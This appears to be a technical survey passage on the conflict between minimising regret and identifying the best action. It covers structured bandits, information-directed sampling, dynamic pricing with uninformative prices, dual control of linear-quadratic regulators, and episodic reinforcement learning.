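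The learner needs enough evidence against every rival, which is the same constraint as in the calculation of the characteristic time. The objective is now lost reward instead of the number of samples, so playing the best action adds nothing to it. If the actions are unrelated, the solution is the Lai–Robbins bound.

In the three-action example with ε below ¼, the solution sets α to 8 for the probe and 0 for the runner-up, so c* = 8. Above ¼, the runner-up provides evidence with less regret than the probe. Removing the probe raises c* from 8 to 2/ε. This is a 25-fold increase at ε = 0.01, whereas removing a bad arm from an ordinary bandit makes the problem easier.

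As with Track-and-Stop, the learner has to work from estimates. Lattimore and Szepesvári have it start with a short warm-up, solve the problem for the estimated environment, and play each action as many times as the solution prescribes. If the estimates later move too far from their warm-up values, the learner discards its data and runs UCB. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that this method's regret matches the bound in the long run, but they call the method "extraordinarily naive" and say their analysis is far from showing that it is optimal in finite time.

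### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy propose a rule that compares loss and information in each round, without solving for the long-run play counts. The learner starts with a probability for each possible environment and updates these probabilities as rewards arrive. In each round, it chooses the probabilities with which it plays the actions so as to minimise the information ratio:

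(expected loss in this round)² / (expected information gained about which action is best)

The information gained is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the learner is about the best action. If K actions are equally likely to be best, the entropy is log K.

The square in the numerator gives a bound on total regret. If the ratio never exceeds Ψ, the loss in any round is at most √(Ψ · g), where g is the information gained in that round. The total information gained cannot exceed the learner's initial entropy H, so the expected regret over n rounds is at most √(Ψ · H · n).

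Russo and Van Roy illustrate the rule with an example in which one action reveals which of the others is best. One of K candidate actions, numbered 1 to K, gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, with each equally likely to be the good one. Another action, numbered 0, gives a reward of 1/(2θ) if candidate θ is the good one. Action 0 is never the best action because its reward is at most ½, but the reward is noiseless, so trying it once identifies the good candidate.

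Optimism and Thompson sampling play only actions that could be the best, so they ignore action 0 and try the candidates one by one. With K = 100, they lose an average of 49.5 before they find the good one. In the first round, playing a candidate has an expected loss of 0.99 and yields 0.056 units of information, while playing action 0 has an expected loss of 0.97 and yields log 100 = 4.6 units. The ratio of squared expected loss to information is therefore 17.5 for a candidate and 0.21 for action 0. Because information-directed sampling favors a low ratio, it plays action 0 once and then the good candidate, and its regret stays below 1 for any K.

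In a second example, one of d components is valuable, and the learner can spread a fixed effort over any set of components. Every set of remaining candidates has the same expected reward, so the learner gives up no expected reward by testing half of them at a time. This finds the valuable component in log₂ d steps, or 10 steps for 1,024 components. Optimism and Thompson sampling again test single components, because only a single component can be the best action, so they may need up to about 1,000 steps.

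The rule measures information about the best action rather than the whole environment, to avoid learning things that do not matter. For example, suppose a shop can display any number of products and wants the customer to find a favourite. Displaying everything is always best, so there is nothing to learn about which action is best. Under a variant that counts all information about the customer's tastes, the shop would keep removing the favourite products from the display to discover how the customer ranks the rest.

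The learner sometimes also has to choose at random. Suppose one action is known to succeed half the time, and another succeeds either 75% or 25% of the time. For some starting probabilities, a deterministic rule that depends only on the current probabilities will either never try the uncertain action or never stop playing it. Its regret then grows in proportion to n. The learner can always minimise the information ratio by randomising between two actions.

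### Noise and computation

The example with 100 candidates depends on noiseless rewards. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the learner would need billions of plays of action 0 to distinguish candidate 99 from candidate 100, because the action's average reward would differ by only 0.00005 between the two. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) proves that with an unlimited list of candidates, one play of such an action is enough if rewards are noiseless, but no fixed number of plays is enough if they have any amount of Gaussian noise.

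In a case between these extremes, the informative action's average reward rises in equal steps with the index of the good candidate. With substantial noise, the learner needs on the order of K^(2/3) plays, up to logarithmic factors. A good strategy plays the informative action until about K^(2/3) candidates remain, then tests those individually.

Even noiseless information can be computationally hard to use. In another construction, the first action's reward encodes a logical formula. The learner can solve the formula to find which action to play next, and that action's reward identifies the best one. Two plays therefore provide enough information, but no algorithm can always find the best action in practical (polynomial) computing time unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

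### Reaching the Graves–Lai bound

Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling*, prove that a modified version of information-directed sampling reaches the Graves–Lai bound in linear bandits. The original guarantee for information-directed sampling does not establish this. The modified version needs no prior probabilities and measures information as evidence against the closest rival environments. Once the evidence against every rival passes a threshold of about log n, the learner plays the action that looks best. The threshold rises with time, and when it overtakes the evidence, the learner explores again.

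In the long run, this learner plays only the actions that minimise

gap − c* · (evidence per play)

so c* acts as a price for evidence. In the three-action example, with c* = 8 and ε = 0.01, the best action scores 0 and the probe scores 1 − 8/8 = 0. The runner-up scores 0.01 − 0.0004 = 0.0096, so the learner stops playing it. This is the allocation that optimism and Thompson sampling miss.

The same algorithm has a worst-case regret of order d√n · log n, where d is the number of coordinates. This matches the best known bound for optimistic methods. The long-run result requires a single best action whose coordinates are not all zero. Its lower-order terms can grow exponentially as the smallest gap shrinks, so the result alone does not show that the method works well in runs of ordinary length.

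Kirschner and colleagues simulated the three-action example with ε = 0.01, a noise variance of 0.1 and a million rounds. Their method's regret reached the optimal growth rate after about 100,000 rounds and was much lower than that of LinUCB, the standard optimistic method. On randomly generated problems with six actions, the two methods performed comparably. The advantage is large when a bad action is very informative, but many problems have no such action.

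A simpler rule can have a similar effect. In *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits*, Bian and Tan (2024) give each action an index based on its squared estimated gap divided by the uncertainty of its estimated reward, and play the action with the lowest index. They simulated the three-action example ten times at each of three values of ε. Their methods had much lower regret than LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling, and one did about as well as information-directed sampling. Bian and Tan tuned every method's margins and reported its best result, so the ranking might differ for a user who could not tune in advance. They prove guarantees on worst-case regret, but do not prove that their methods reach the Graves–Lai bound.

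### When the fastest search is costly

In the three-action example, playing the probe lowers regret and speeds up identification, but in other structured problems the quickest way to identify the best action has high regret. Researchers have proposed several general measures of how hard a structured problem is, including the decision-estimation coefficient, but Brukhim and colleagues directly compare minimizing regret with identifying the best action. They define the query complexity of a class of environments as the smallest number of plays needed to find a best or nearly best action, with a given reliability, in every environment in the class.

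The first construction has no noise. The actions are the nodes of a binary tree with d levels below the root and 2^d leaves at the bottom. One leaf, the winning leaf, gives a reward of 1, and the other leaves give 0. Below the root, the internal nodes on the path to the winning leaf also give 0. The root and all remaining internal nodes give 1 − Δ. The learner knows these rules but not which leaf wins.

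A learner can find the winning leaf in d plays by working down the tree. At each level above the leaves, it plays one of the two nodes below its current position. A reward of 0 means that this node is on the path to the winning leaf, and a reward of 1 − Δ means that the other one is. At the bottom, playing one of the two remaining leaves shows which one wins. No learner can always find the winning leaf in fewer plays, because each action has at most two possible rewards and there are 2^d leaves to tell apart.

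To finish in d plays, the learner has to halve the set of possible leaves with each play, so it must work down one level at a time. Whichever nodes it chooses, there is an environment in which all d of them give a reward of 0, and its regret there is d. A learner that stays at the root has a regret of Δ per round. With d = 20 and Δ = 0.1, the fastest search finds the winning leaf among about a million in 20 plays, with a regret of up to 20. Staying at the root for those 20 rounds has a regret of 2. The search is the better choice if the run lasts more than 200 rounds.

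Brukhim and colleagues state this lower bound for any learner that is sure to find the winning leaf within the available rounds, which is too broad for this construction. Their proof assumes that a reward of 0 never rules out more than half of the remaining leaves, which is false if the learner skips levels. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.001, a learner can check the 512 nodes just above the leaves one at a time. Each miss adds 0.001 to its regret, and after a hit only two leaves remain, so its total regret is at most about 2.5. The fastest search can have a regret of 10. Regret and speed still conflict here, because the slower search can avoid most of that regret but may need 512 plays instead of 10.

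In the second construction, rewards have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. One of the K ordinary arms has a mean reward of 1, and the rest have slightly lower means. About log₂ K other actions, called coded actions, have mean rewards slightly above or below ½. Their pattern of high and low means encodes the number of the best arm in binary.

In the smallest case, two ordinary arms give rewards of 1 and 0.96, and one coded action gives 0.6 or 0.4 depending on which arm is better. A learner can identify the better arm with 75% accuracy by playing the coded action 46 times, for a regret of between 18 and 28. Comparing the two arms equally takes about 1,140 plays to reach the same accuracy, for a regret of about 23. The coded action is therefore about 25 times faster, with similar regret. But a learner that played either ordinary arm for all 46 rounds, without trying to identify the better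 one, would have a regret of at most 1.8.

For any d, there is a class of this kind with a query complexity between d and 80d. Any learner that identifies the best arm within T rounds with 75% reliability has expected regret of at least d/128 in some environment of the class. UCB, restricted to the ordinary arms, keeps its regret below 8√(2T log T). If T grows more slowly than d², then √T eventually becomes much smaller than d, so no learner can both identify the best arm in time and have regret of order √T, even ignoring logarithmic factors. The constants are loose: with T = d, the lower bound exceeds UCB's upper bound only when d is above about 36 million, although the two-arm case shows the same effect within 46 rounds.

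Bubeck and colleagues found a conflict between regret and accuracy in very long runs. In these two constructions, the conflict appears in short runs, because the learner must give up reward to get information before it has time to use it. In a long enough run, the reward from playing the right action makes up for the reward lost in finding it.

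## Optimal prices and controls that yield no information

In the three-action example, the learner lost little reward getting its evidence from a bad action far from the best one. A learner that sets a price, or the strength of a correction, can also try values very close to the one it believes is best, which lose almost nothing. In many such problems, however, the information shrinks as fast as the loss, and the best value itself provides none.

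### Demand curves that cross at the best price

A seller offers the same item to one customer after another. Each customer sees a price p and buys with probability d(p), which economists call the demand curve. Suppose the seller knows that

d(p) = 0.5 − b(p − 1)

but does not know b, which measures how strongly sales fall as the price rises. All these curves cross at a price of 1, where half the customers buy whatever b is. A price of 1 is therefore uninformative: sales at that price give the seller no evidence about b.

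The expected revenue per customer, p · d(p), is highest at a price of 1/2 + 1/(4b). This price is 1.125 if b is 0.4, 1 if b is 0.5, and 0.917 if b is 0.6. When b is 0.5, a seller who always charges 1 has no regret and never learns b.

To learn b, the seller has to charge something else. With b = 0.5, a price of p loses (p − 1)²/2 per customer. Now take a rival environment in which b is 0.5 + δ. At price p, the purchase probabilities in the two environments differ by δ(p − 1). Both are close to 1/2 for prices near 1, so each customer yields about 2δ²(p − 1)² units of evidence. The loss and the evidence are both proportional to the squared deviation from 1, and adding them up over all customers gives

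evidence = 4δ² · regret

All prices near 1 add the same regret per unit of evidence, whereas the probe and the runner-up in the three-action example add different amounts. Each unit of evidence adds 25 to the regret if δ is 0.1, and 2,500 if δ is 0.01.

### The √T lower bound

In the rival environment, the best price is about 1 − δ, and a seller who keeps charging 1 loses about δ²/2 per customer. Let R be the seller's regret over T customers when b is 0.5. If b were instead 0.5 + δ, with δ = 1/(2√R), the seller would have only about one unit of evidence for the difference and would often miss it. Missing it would cost the seller about T · δ²/2 = T/(8R). The table gives the leading-order figures for a million customers.

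| Regret when b = 0.5 (R) | Change in b that yields one unit of evidence | Loss from missing that change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 12,500 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1,250 |
| 354 | 0.027 | 353 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 125 |

Less exploration increases the possible loss in the last column, and the two balance when R is of order √T. An ordinary bandit with fixed gaps has only logarithmic regret because the alternatives stay a fixed distance away. Here they can be arbitrarily close, so a longer run makes smaller differences in b worth detecting.

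Bretagnolle and Huber's inequality turns this balance into a proof. Let R now be the larger of the seller's regrets in the two environments, and again set δ = 1/(2√R), so that the evidence is at most about one unit. For each customer, consider whether the price is above or below the midpoint between the two best prices. The probabilities of being on the wrong side in the two environments then sum to at least ½ · exp(−1), or 0.18. A price on the wrong side loses at least about δ²/8 = 1/(32R). Adding over T customers gives

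2R ≥ 0.18 · T/(32R)

so R is at least about 0.05√T. For a million customers, the seller must lose about 50 in one of the two environments.

Broder and Rusmevichientong (2012), in *Dynamic Pricing Under a General Parametric Choice Model*, established the √T rate for a broad class of demand curves by proving a lower bound for every pricing policy and giving a policy that matches it. Javanmard, Nazerzadeh and Shao (2020), in *Multi-Product Dynamic Pricing in High-Dimensions with Heterogeneous Price Sensitivity*, adapted the proof to logistic demand curves, combining one inequality for the regret that comes with learning and another for the regret that comes with not learning. Their lower bound is √T divided by about 8.5 million, so over a million customers it guarantees a loss of at least only 0.0001. The proof therefore establishes how regret grows but gives almost no information about its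 size in a particular market.

*Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025) uses the same construction for a seller who faces two groups of buyers and a fairness constraint on prices. Its lower bound uses demand curves that all predict the same sales at the best prices.

A simple test achieves √T regret in the crossing example. The seller charges 0.8 to half of the first 12,500 customers and 1.2 to the other half, then estimates b and charges everyone else the best price for that estimate. If b is 0.5, the test loses 250. The estimate of b has a standard error of about 0.022, which adds a loss of about 240 over the remaining customers. The total loss is about 490, or 0.1% of the revenue that a seller who knew b would earn.

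Broder and Rusmevichientong's policy can be run without knowing T. It works in cycles that each start with a few fixed test prices and then charge the best price for the estimated demand curve. In *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Discounting*, Feng, Dawande and colleagues use the fact that each cycle adds at most a constant to the regret. The second part of cycle h has about h customers, and the squared error of the estimated price is then of order 1/h, so the two factors cancel. Since the cycles get longer, T customers fill at most about √(2T) of them.

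### When regret falls to log T

Broder and Rusmevichientong also prove that regret need only grow as log T when the demand curves are well separated. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing* (2024) describes this as the case where the curves do not overlap at any price, so every price is informative.

Suppose the seller knows the slope of the demand curve but not its height, so d(p) = a − 0.5p with a unknown. The best price is a, and sales at every price depend on a, so the seller keeps learning while charging the price it believes is best. With a near 1, the variance of its estimate is about 0.25/t after t customers, and the expected loss on the next customer is about 0.125/t. Over a million customers, these losses add up to about 2, compared with 490 for the test above.

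In *Dynamic Pricing in High-dimensions*, Javanmard and Nazerzadeh (2018) find the same division in a model where a product's value depends on many features. If the seller knows how sensitive customers are to price, regret is logarithmic in T. If the seller doesn't, uninformative prices exist and the √T bound applies again.

In the crossing example, the demand curves meet at the price that is best for one of them. When neither the height nor the slope of a linear demand curve is known, every curve has others that cross it at its best price. If average demand is 1.1 − 0.5p, for example, the best price is 1.1 and average demand there is 0.55. Every other line through that point predicts the same average sales at 1.1, so a seller who has found the best price and keeps charging it gets no further evidence about the slope.

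*Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014) proves the √T bound for this case with a different argument. Let S be the seller's expected total squared pricing error over T customers, in the worst case. S also measures the information the seller has collected, so the expected squared error for each customer must be at least c/(c′ + S), where c and c′ are constants. Summing this bound over T customers gives S · (c′ + S) ≥ c · T, to leading order, so S must grow at least as fast as √T.

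Keskin and Zeevi also study a seller who already knows demand at one price. Banks, for example, often keep the interest rate on a loan fixed for long periods, so they know how many customers accept that rate but not how many would accept a different one. Regret then grows only as log T, provided the best price differs from this incumbent price. Prices near the best one are then also away from the incumbent, so a seller who charges them keeps learning about demand at no extra loss.

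The crossing example is such a case, with an incumbent price of 1. If the best price is a small distance g from 1, the leading-order regret is about log T/(8g²). For a million customers, this is about 170 at g = 0.1 and about 17,000 at g = 0.01. In the second case, a seller who charged everybody 1 would lose only 50. The logarithmic rate therefore describes only runs long enough for the seller to detect the distance g. For any given T, some values of b are so close to 0.5 that the √T bound still applies.

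Uninformative prices can also raise regret when the demand curve has jumps and the best price is far better than its known competitors. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Perchet (2019), in *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations*, consider a market where half the buyers would pay up to 0.5 and the rest would pay nothing. The best price is 0.5, which earns an average of 0.25 per buyer. In a second possible market, half the buyers would still pay up to 0.5, but an additional small fraction η would pay up to (1 − η)/2, and this slightly lower price is best. A price of 0.5 sells to exactly half the buyers in both markets, so the seller can detect the extra group only by trying the lower price. In the first market, each trial of the lower price reduces expected revenue by η/4.

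If η is of order 1/√T, both testing for the group and missing it lead to regret of order √T. The first market has a gap of 0.25 between its two possible valuations, which would be large enough for logarithmic regret in an ordinary bandit, but here the seller does not know which prices buyers are willing to pay. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that regret becomes logarithmic if the seller knows a lower limit on the size of the drops in the demand curve, because the seller can then ignore very small groups.

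### Incomplete learning

A seller who follows an optimal policy may stop learning before finding the best price. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices to maximise expected discounted revenue, where later sales count for less, may settle on the wrong price for ever. Tehrani, Zhai and Zhao explain in *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) that the optimal policy in this type of bandit problem eventually settles on one arm, which need not be the best.

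A small example shows why this can be optimal. The usual price earns 0.5 per customer. A new price earns either 0.6 or 0.3, and one trial would reveal which. Each customer counts 10% less than the one before. If the seller assigns probability q to the new price earning 0.6, trying it has an expected immediate loss of 0.2 − 0.3q and an expected later gain of 0.9q, so the trial is worthwhile only if q is above 1/6. At q = 10%, the optimal seller never tries the new price and has a 10% chance of giving up 0.1 per customer forever. If each customer counts only 1% less than the one before, the threshold falls to about 2%.

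Rothschild's seller has made no mistake by its own objective, since discounting limits the value of information. With 40,000 customers, Feng and colleagues' policy makes 198 price tests if discounting makes each customer count 0.01% less than the one before, and only 6 if each counts 10% less. Broder and Rusmevichientong's policy makes 562 tests in both cases.

Sellers who ignore the value of information can get stuck more often. A common approach is to estimate demand from past sales, charge the price that would be best if the estimate were correct, and repeat. Keskin and Zeevi cite a consulting report that found such myopic pricing in many industries. They trace one version of the rule to a 1976 proposal by Anderson and Taylor, who suggested using it to set drug doses. Lai and Robbins showed in 1982 that the rule's estimates may never converge to the truth.

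*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) calculates how often this happens in a simple case. The seller knows that the demand curve is either 1.4 − 0.9p, with a best price of 0.78, or 0.8 − 0.3p, with a best price of 1.33. The myopic seller updates its probability for each curve after every customer, then charges the price with the highest expected revenue. If its probability for the second curve reaches 2/3, that price is 1, where both curves predict the same demand, so its beliefs and price stop changing.

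For linear curves like these, Harrison and colleagues prove that the seller's belief cannot jump over this point, so a seller who starts with a probability of 50% for the second curve ends up at either 0 or 2/3. Under its own beliefs, the seller's expected future belief must equal its present one, so the probability of ending at 2/3 is 3/4. The seller always gets stuck there if the second curve is true, and half the time if the first is. Once stuck, it charges a price of 1 and loses 8% of the achievable revenue under the first curve or 6% under the second. Averaged over both curves, including the cases where the seller does not get stuck, the permanent loss is about 5%.

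The problem does not arise for every pair of curves. Harrison and colleagues also give an example with two logistic curves, where the myopic price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changes. The uninformative price, 0.95, lies between these two prices, so the seller never charges it and learns the true curve quickly.

The first remedy is to ban prices close to the uninformative one. In simulations of the linear example, banning prices within 0.2 of 1 kept the total loss at about 7 times the ideal revenue from one customer, however long the run. Banning only prices within 0.05 of 1 raised the loss to about 40 times that revenue. The second remedy is to charge the myopic price unless the seller's belief is close to 2/3, and to charge a test price when it is. With a well-chosen test price of 0.5, the total loss after 2,000 customers was about 4 times the ideal revenue from one customer.

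Regret stays bounded here because there are only two possible curves and the best price for each one distinguishes it from the other. Once the seller has nearly identified the true curve, it keeps getting evidence without further loss. Tehrani and colleagues extend this to any finite number of curves with a method that needs no prior probabilities, but they also have to assume that the candidate best prices are informative.

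When the height and slope of the demand curve can take any values in a range, the seller has to keep experimenting. One of Keskin and Zeevi's methods charges the myopic price unless it is too close to the average of all past prices, in which case the method moves the price away from that average. The minimum distance shrinks as t^(−1/4), so the squared deviations add up to order √T. In their simulations, this method's regret grew as √T. Regret grew faster when they changed the schedule to experiment less or more, roughly as T^0.64 when the squared deviations grew as T^(1/4) and roughly as T^0.70 when they grew as T^(3/4).

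### From identification bounds to regret bounds

Other lower bounds for pricing come from the difficulty of finding a good price. *The Query Complexity of Uniform Pricing* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies a seller who posts one price to several buyers and sees only whether at least one accepts. With probability at least 2/3, the seller must find a price whose expected revenue is within ε of the best.

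When one buyer's valuation follows a regular distribution, a standard condition in economics, the query complexity (the number of trials needed) is of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues prove that with two such buyers it rises to at least order 1/ε³. Their proof starts from an environment where every price in some interval earns the same revenue. Each rival environment raises revenue by slightly more than ε in one of about 1/ε narrow parts of the interval. Checking one part takes about 1/ε² trials, and trials elsewhere do not help, so finding the right part takes about 1/ε³ trials.

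They then turn this identification bound into a regret bound by a reduction. If the seller has regret R over T trials, a price drawn at random from the seller's record has an expected loss of R/T. When R is at most εT/3, the loss of the drawn price is at most ε with probability at least 2/3, so the seller has solved the identification problem. R must therefore exceed εT/3 if T is smaller than the query complexity.

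If the query complexity is of order 1/ε³, setting ε to order T^(−1/3) gives a regret of at least order T^(2/3). For one regular buyer, the same calculation gives √T. Chen and colleagues report these rates, which differ by a factor of ten for a million customers, ignoring constants.

Such a reduction can miss a conflict between regret and identification. In the crossing example, when b is 0.5, a seller who tests prices of 0.8 and 1.2 can find a price within ε of the best after about 3/ε trials. This is so few that the reduction gives only a constant lower bound on regret. The true regret is of order √T, because the informative prices lose revenue and the best price gives no information.

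### Feedback rules that hide the system

Engineers face the same problem when they steer a machine whose response they do not fully know. In a linear system, the state x might be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and the input u the power of the heating. The next state is

next x = Ax + Bu + noise

where A and B are matrices if there are several states or inputs. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the problem of keeping the average cost low when each step's cost is a quadratic function of x and u. If the controller knows A and B, the best rule is a fixed feedback rule u = Kx, where the matrix K is called the gain. Under this rule,

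next x = (A + BK)x + noise

so even an unlimited amount of data reveals only the combination A + BK. The data fit any other pair A′ and B′ equally well if A′ + B′K is the same. Engineers describe this as a failure of closed-loop identifiability.

Suppose a system has one state and one input, with A = B = 1, noise of variance 1 and a cost of x² + u² per step. The best gain is −0.618, which makes the next state 0.382x plus noise. A system with A = 1.062 and B = 1.1 behaves identically under this gain, so data from a controller that always uses −0.618 can't distinguish the two systems, even though the second system's best gain is −0.639.

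The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described this dilemma in 1960 and called his approach dual control, because each input has to both steer the system and reveal how it behaves. Dynamic programming gives the best balance in principle, but it has to account for every way future observations could change what is known about the system, so the exact calculation is impractical for all but very small problems.

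### Regret in the linear-quadratic regulator

In the one-state system, as in pricing, the added cost and the evidence gained are both proportional to the squared deviation from the best action. An input u adds an average of 2.618 · (u + 0.618x)² to the cost, compared with the best rule. Each step yields δ²(u + 0.618x)²/2 units of evidence against a rival system in which B is higher by δ and A is higher by 0.618δ.

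If the regret over T steps is R, the controller cannot reliably detect values of δ below about √(5.2/R). Missing a change of that size leads to a loss of about 0.9T/R over the run. As in pricing, the two losses balance when R is of order √T.

Max Simchowitz and Dylan Foster proved the general result in *Naive Exploration Is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020). With dₓ states and dᵤ inputs, the lowest achievable regret is of order √(dᵤ² · dₓ · T), up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound rules out logarithmic regret, which some researchers had conjectured was possible because a small error in the gain raises the cost only in proportion to the error's square. The bound compares each system with others very close to it, so the √T rate does not depend on a few unusual systems.

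A simple method achieves this rate. The controller estimates A and B, applies the feedback rule that would be best if the estimates were correct, and adds random noise to the input. From time to time it updates the estimates and reduces the noise. In the one-state example, noise with a standard deviation proportional to t^(−1/4) gives the right balance, the same power as in Keskin and Zeevi's pricing rule. More elaborate exploration could improve the constant in the regret, but it could improve the growth with T and with the numbers of states and inputs by at most logarithmic factors.

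Partial knowledge of the system can remove the problem, just as knowing demand at one price can. If the controller knows B, it can work out A from the combination A + BK. If it knows A, it can work out B from the same combination, unless the best gain is zero and B drops out. *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (Cassel, Cohen and Koren, 2020) shows that regret can grow as slowly as a power of log T in both cases. When only B is unknown, this rate requires a condition on the best gain. Without that condition, √T regret is again unavoidable.

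### Exploration aimed at the task

If only the final controller matters, adding the same noise to every input is usually wasteful, because errors in some parts of A and B hardly change the best controller while errors in others change it a lot. In *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021), Andrew Wagenmaker, Max Simchowitz and Kevin Jamieson give an algorithm that estimates which errors matter for the task and chooses inputs that reduce them. They prove that its final accuracy is close to the best possible for the particular system and task, and better than that of exploration that ignores the task.

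In the one-state example, the feedback rule u = −x/3 gives informative inputs. Near A = B = 1, a small error in A changes the best gain three times as much as an equal error in B, and in the opposite direction. The controller therefore needs an accurate estimate of A − B/3, which is exactly the combination that can be estimated from data collected under this rule. The table shows how long different rules take to estimate the best gain with a standard error of about 0.03, according to large-sample formulas.

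| Feedback rule | Variance of the added noise | Steps | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.618x | 0.01 | 6,150 | 161 |
| u = −0.618x | 0.1 | 1,090 | 286 |
| u = −0.618x | 1 | 350 | 915 |
| u = −x/3 | none | 380 | 146 |

The rule u = −x/3 raises the average cost per step by 24% compared with the best rule, so it would be a poor permanent controller. As an experiment, it is about as fast as adding noise with variance 1 and has less than a sixth of the regret. Very small noise has nearly as little regret as u = −x/3 but takes 16 times as long. Simple noise can therefore be adequate for keeping regret low over a long run, but it is inefficient for finding a good controller quickly.

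The targeted rule works only once the controller has a rough estimate of the system, because the factor of 1/3 depends on A and B, and feedback without noise leaves every other combination of them unknown. A controller that starts without an estimate must first try more varied inputs, then concentrate on the combination that matters.

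## Reinforcement learning when a poor action leads to the state that must be studied

The controller in the previous section could try any input at any moment. In many problems, an action is available only in certain situations, so a learner has to reach one of them before it can study the action. A chess program can practise a particular endgame only by playing moves that lead to it, and those may be bad moves.

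The standard model for such problems is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP), with S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps. At each step, the learner sees the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to the next state. The distributions of the reward and next state depend only on the current state, the action and the step. After H steps the environment resets, so a mistake never affects later episodes.

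A policy specifies an action for every state and step, and its value is the expected total reward of an episode. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best. The regret over K episodes is the sum, over those episodes, of the best value minus the value of the policy the learner plays. A PAC learner must return an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, and its score is the number of episodes it uses.

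Even an MDP with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps has about 10³⁰ policies, so the learner cannot test them one by one. But what it observes in a state under one policy also helps it evaluate other policies that pass through that state, just as trying one action in a structured bandit gives information about others.

### Worst-case bounds

In the hardest environments of a given size, every learner faces the limits

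regret ≥ c · √(H³SAK)

episodes for PAC ≥ c′ · (H³SA/ε²) · log(1/δ)

where c and c′ are constants. The second bound, from *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020), requires at least 11 states, 4 actions and 6 steps, with ε at most H/24. If the horizon is too short for the learner to reach every state, a smaller number replaces S. Both bounds allow the transition probabilities to change from step to step. When they stay the same, H² replaces H³ in the PAC bound.

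The hard environments have one combination of step, state and action that is slightly better than the rest. It adds about ε/H to the probability of entering a state with a reward of 1 at every remaining step, which adds about ε to the value of the episode. The number of samples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference, so checking one combination takes about (H/ε)² episodes, and checking all HSA combinations takes about H³SA/ε². For regret, the hardest ε is √(H³SA/K), which is just too small to detect in K episodes. Losing that much in each of K episodes gives a regret of √(H³SAK).

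For a fixed ε, doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the number of episodes by eight. If ε is a fixed share of the largest possible reward, H, the number only doubles.

UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm from 2017, comes within logarithmic factors of the regret bound. It estimates the transition probabilities from past visits, adds a bonus to the reward of every action it has rarely tried, and plays the policy that would be best if these inflated rewards were real. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) removed the last logarithmic factors. The new bonuses shrink faster as visits accumulate, so the learner's estimates are sometimes too low, and most of the proof limits the effect of these underestimates.

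Zamir and colleagues' result holds only when the number of episodes is large enough. With 20 states, 4 actions, 15 steps and a billion episodes, the bonus in their proof exceeds the largest possible reward until the learner has tried an action about 117 million times in the same state and step. They did not try to optimise the constants in the proof, and expect that others could improve them greatly.

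### Returning one of the policies played

As with bandits, a learner can recommend a policy drawn at random from those it has played, and the expected loss is the regret per episode. This is called online-to-batch conversion. If regret is at most √(CK), with C of order H³SA, the expected loss is at most √(C/K). By Markov's inequality, the loss exceeds ε with probability at most √(C/K)/ε, which is δ when

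K = C/(ε²δ²)

This depends on S, A, H and ε in the same way as the PAC lower bound, but with a factor of 1/δ² instead of log(1/δ). At δ = 1%, that factor is 10,000 instead of 4.6.

Repeating the experiment removes most of this excess. A run of 16C/ε² episodes returns a policy within ε/2 of the best at least half the time. Seven independent runs take 112C/ε² episodes instead of 10,000C/ε², and the chance that all seven fail is below 0.8%. The learner then plays each of the seven policies enough times to pick a good one, and the number of episodes this takes does not depend on S or A. Zamir and colleagues also use repeated runs, and match the PAC lower bound up to constants in some regimes.

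In the worst case, then, a low-regret learner is also close to the best possible at finding a good policy, as we would expect from the worst-case rates for bandits. But the two goals conflict again when we consider particular environments.

### A state that good play rarely reaches

*Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2022) gives a two-step example. The learner starts in state s₀. The good first action gives a reward of 1 and leads to state s₁ with probability 1 − p and to s₂ with probability p. The bad first action gives no reward and always leads to s₂. In both s₁ and s₂, the learner faces a two-armed bandit. The worse arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the better arm does so with probability 1/2 + Δ₁ in s₁ and 1/2 + Δ₂ in s₂.

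To return the best policy, the learner has to identify the better arm in both states. A low-regret learner nearly always takes the good first action, so it reaches s₂ in only a fraction p of its episodes. Up to constants, it needs

(1/Δ₁² + 1/(pΔ₂²)) · log(1/δ)

episodes. A learner that takes the bad first action on purpose needs only

(1/Δ₁² + 1/Δ₂²) · log(1/δ)

With p = 0.01 and both gaps equal to 0.1, the factors in front of log(1/δ) are 10,100 and 200.

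The leading-order estimate for success rates of 50% and 60% at δ = 1% was about 910 samples, so the learner needs about that many visits to each of s₁ and s₂. Each deliberate trip to s₂ adds 1 to the regret and replaces 100 episodes of waiting.

| Deliberate trips to s₂ | Total episodes | Regret from the trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91,000 | 0 |
| 455 | 45,955 | 455 |
| 800 | 11,800 | 800 |
| 901 | 1,820 | 901 |

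Wagenmaker and colleagues call a learner low-regret if its regret is at most C₁K^α + C₂ for some α below 1. Their lower bound applies only when log(1/δ)/Δ₂² is large compared with C₂ and with a quantity that grows with C₁ and 1/p. Otherwise, a learner can make many deliberate trips and still count as low-regret. If the learner is allowed a regret of √K and uses all of it on trips, it finishes the example in about 66,000 episodes. If it is allowed 5√K, it finishes in about 20,000. The full factor of 1/p appears only when the allowed regret is small compared with the number of visits required.

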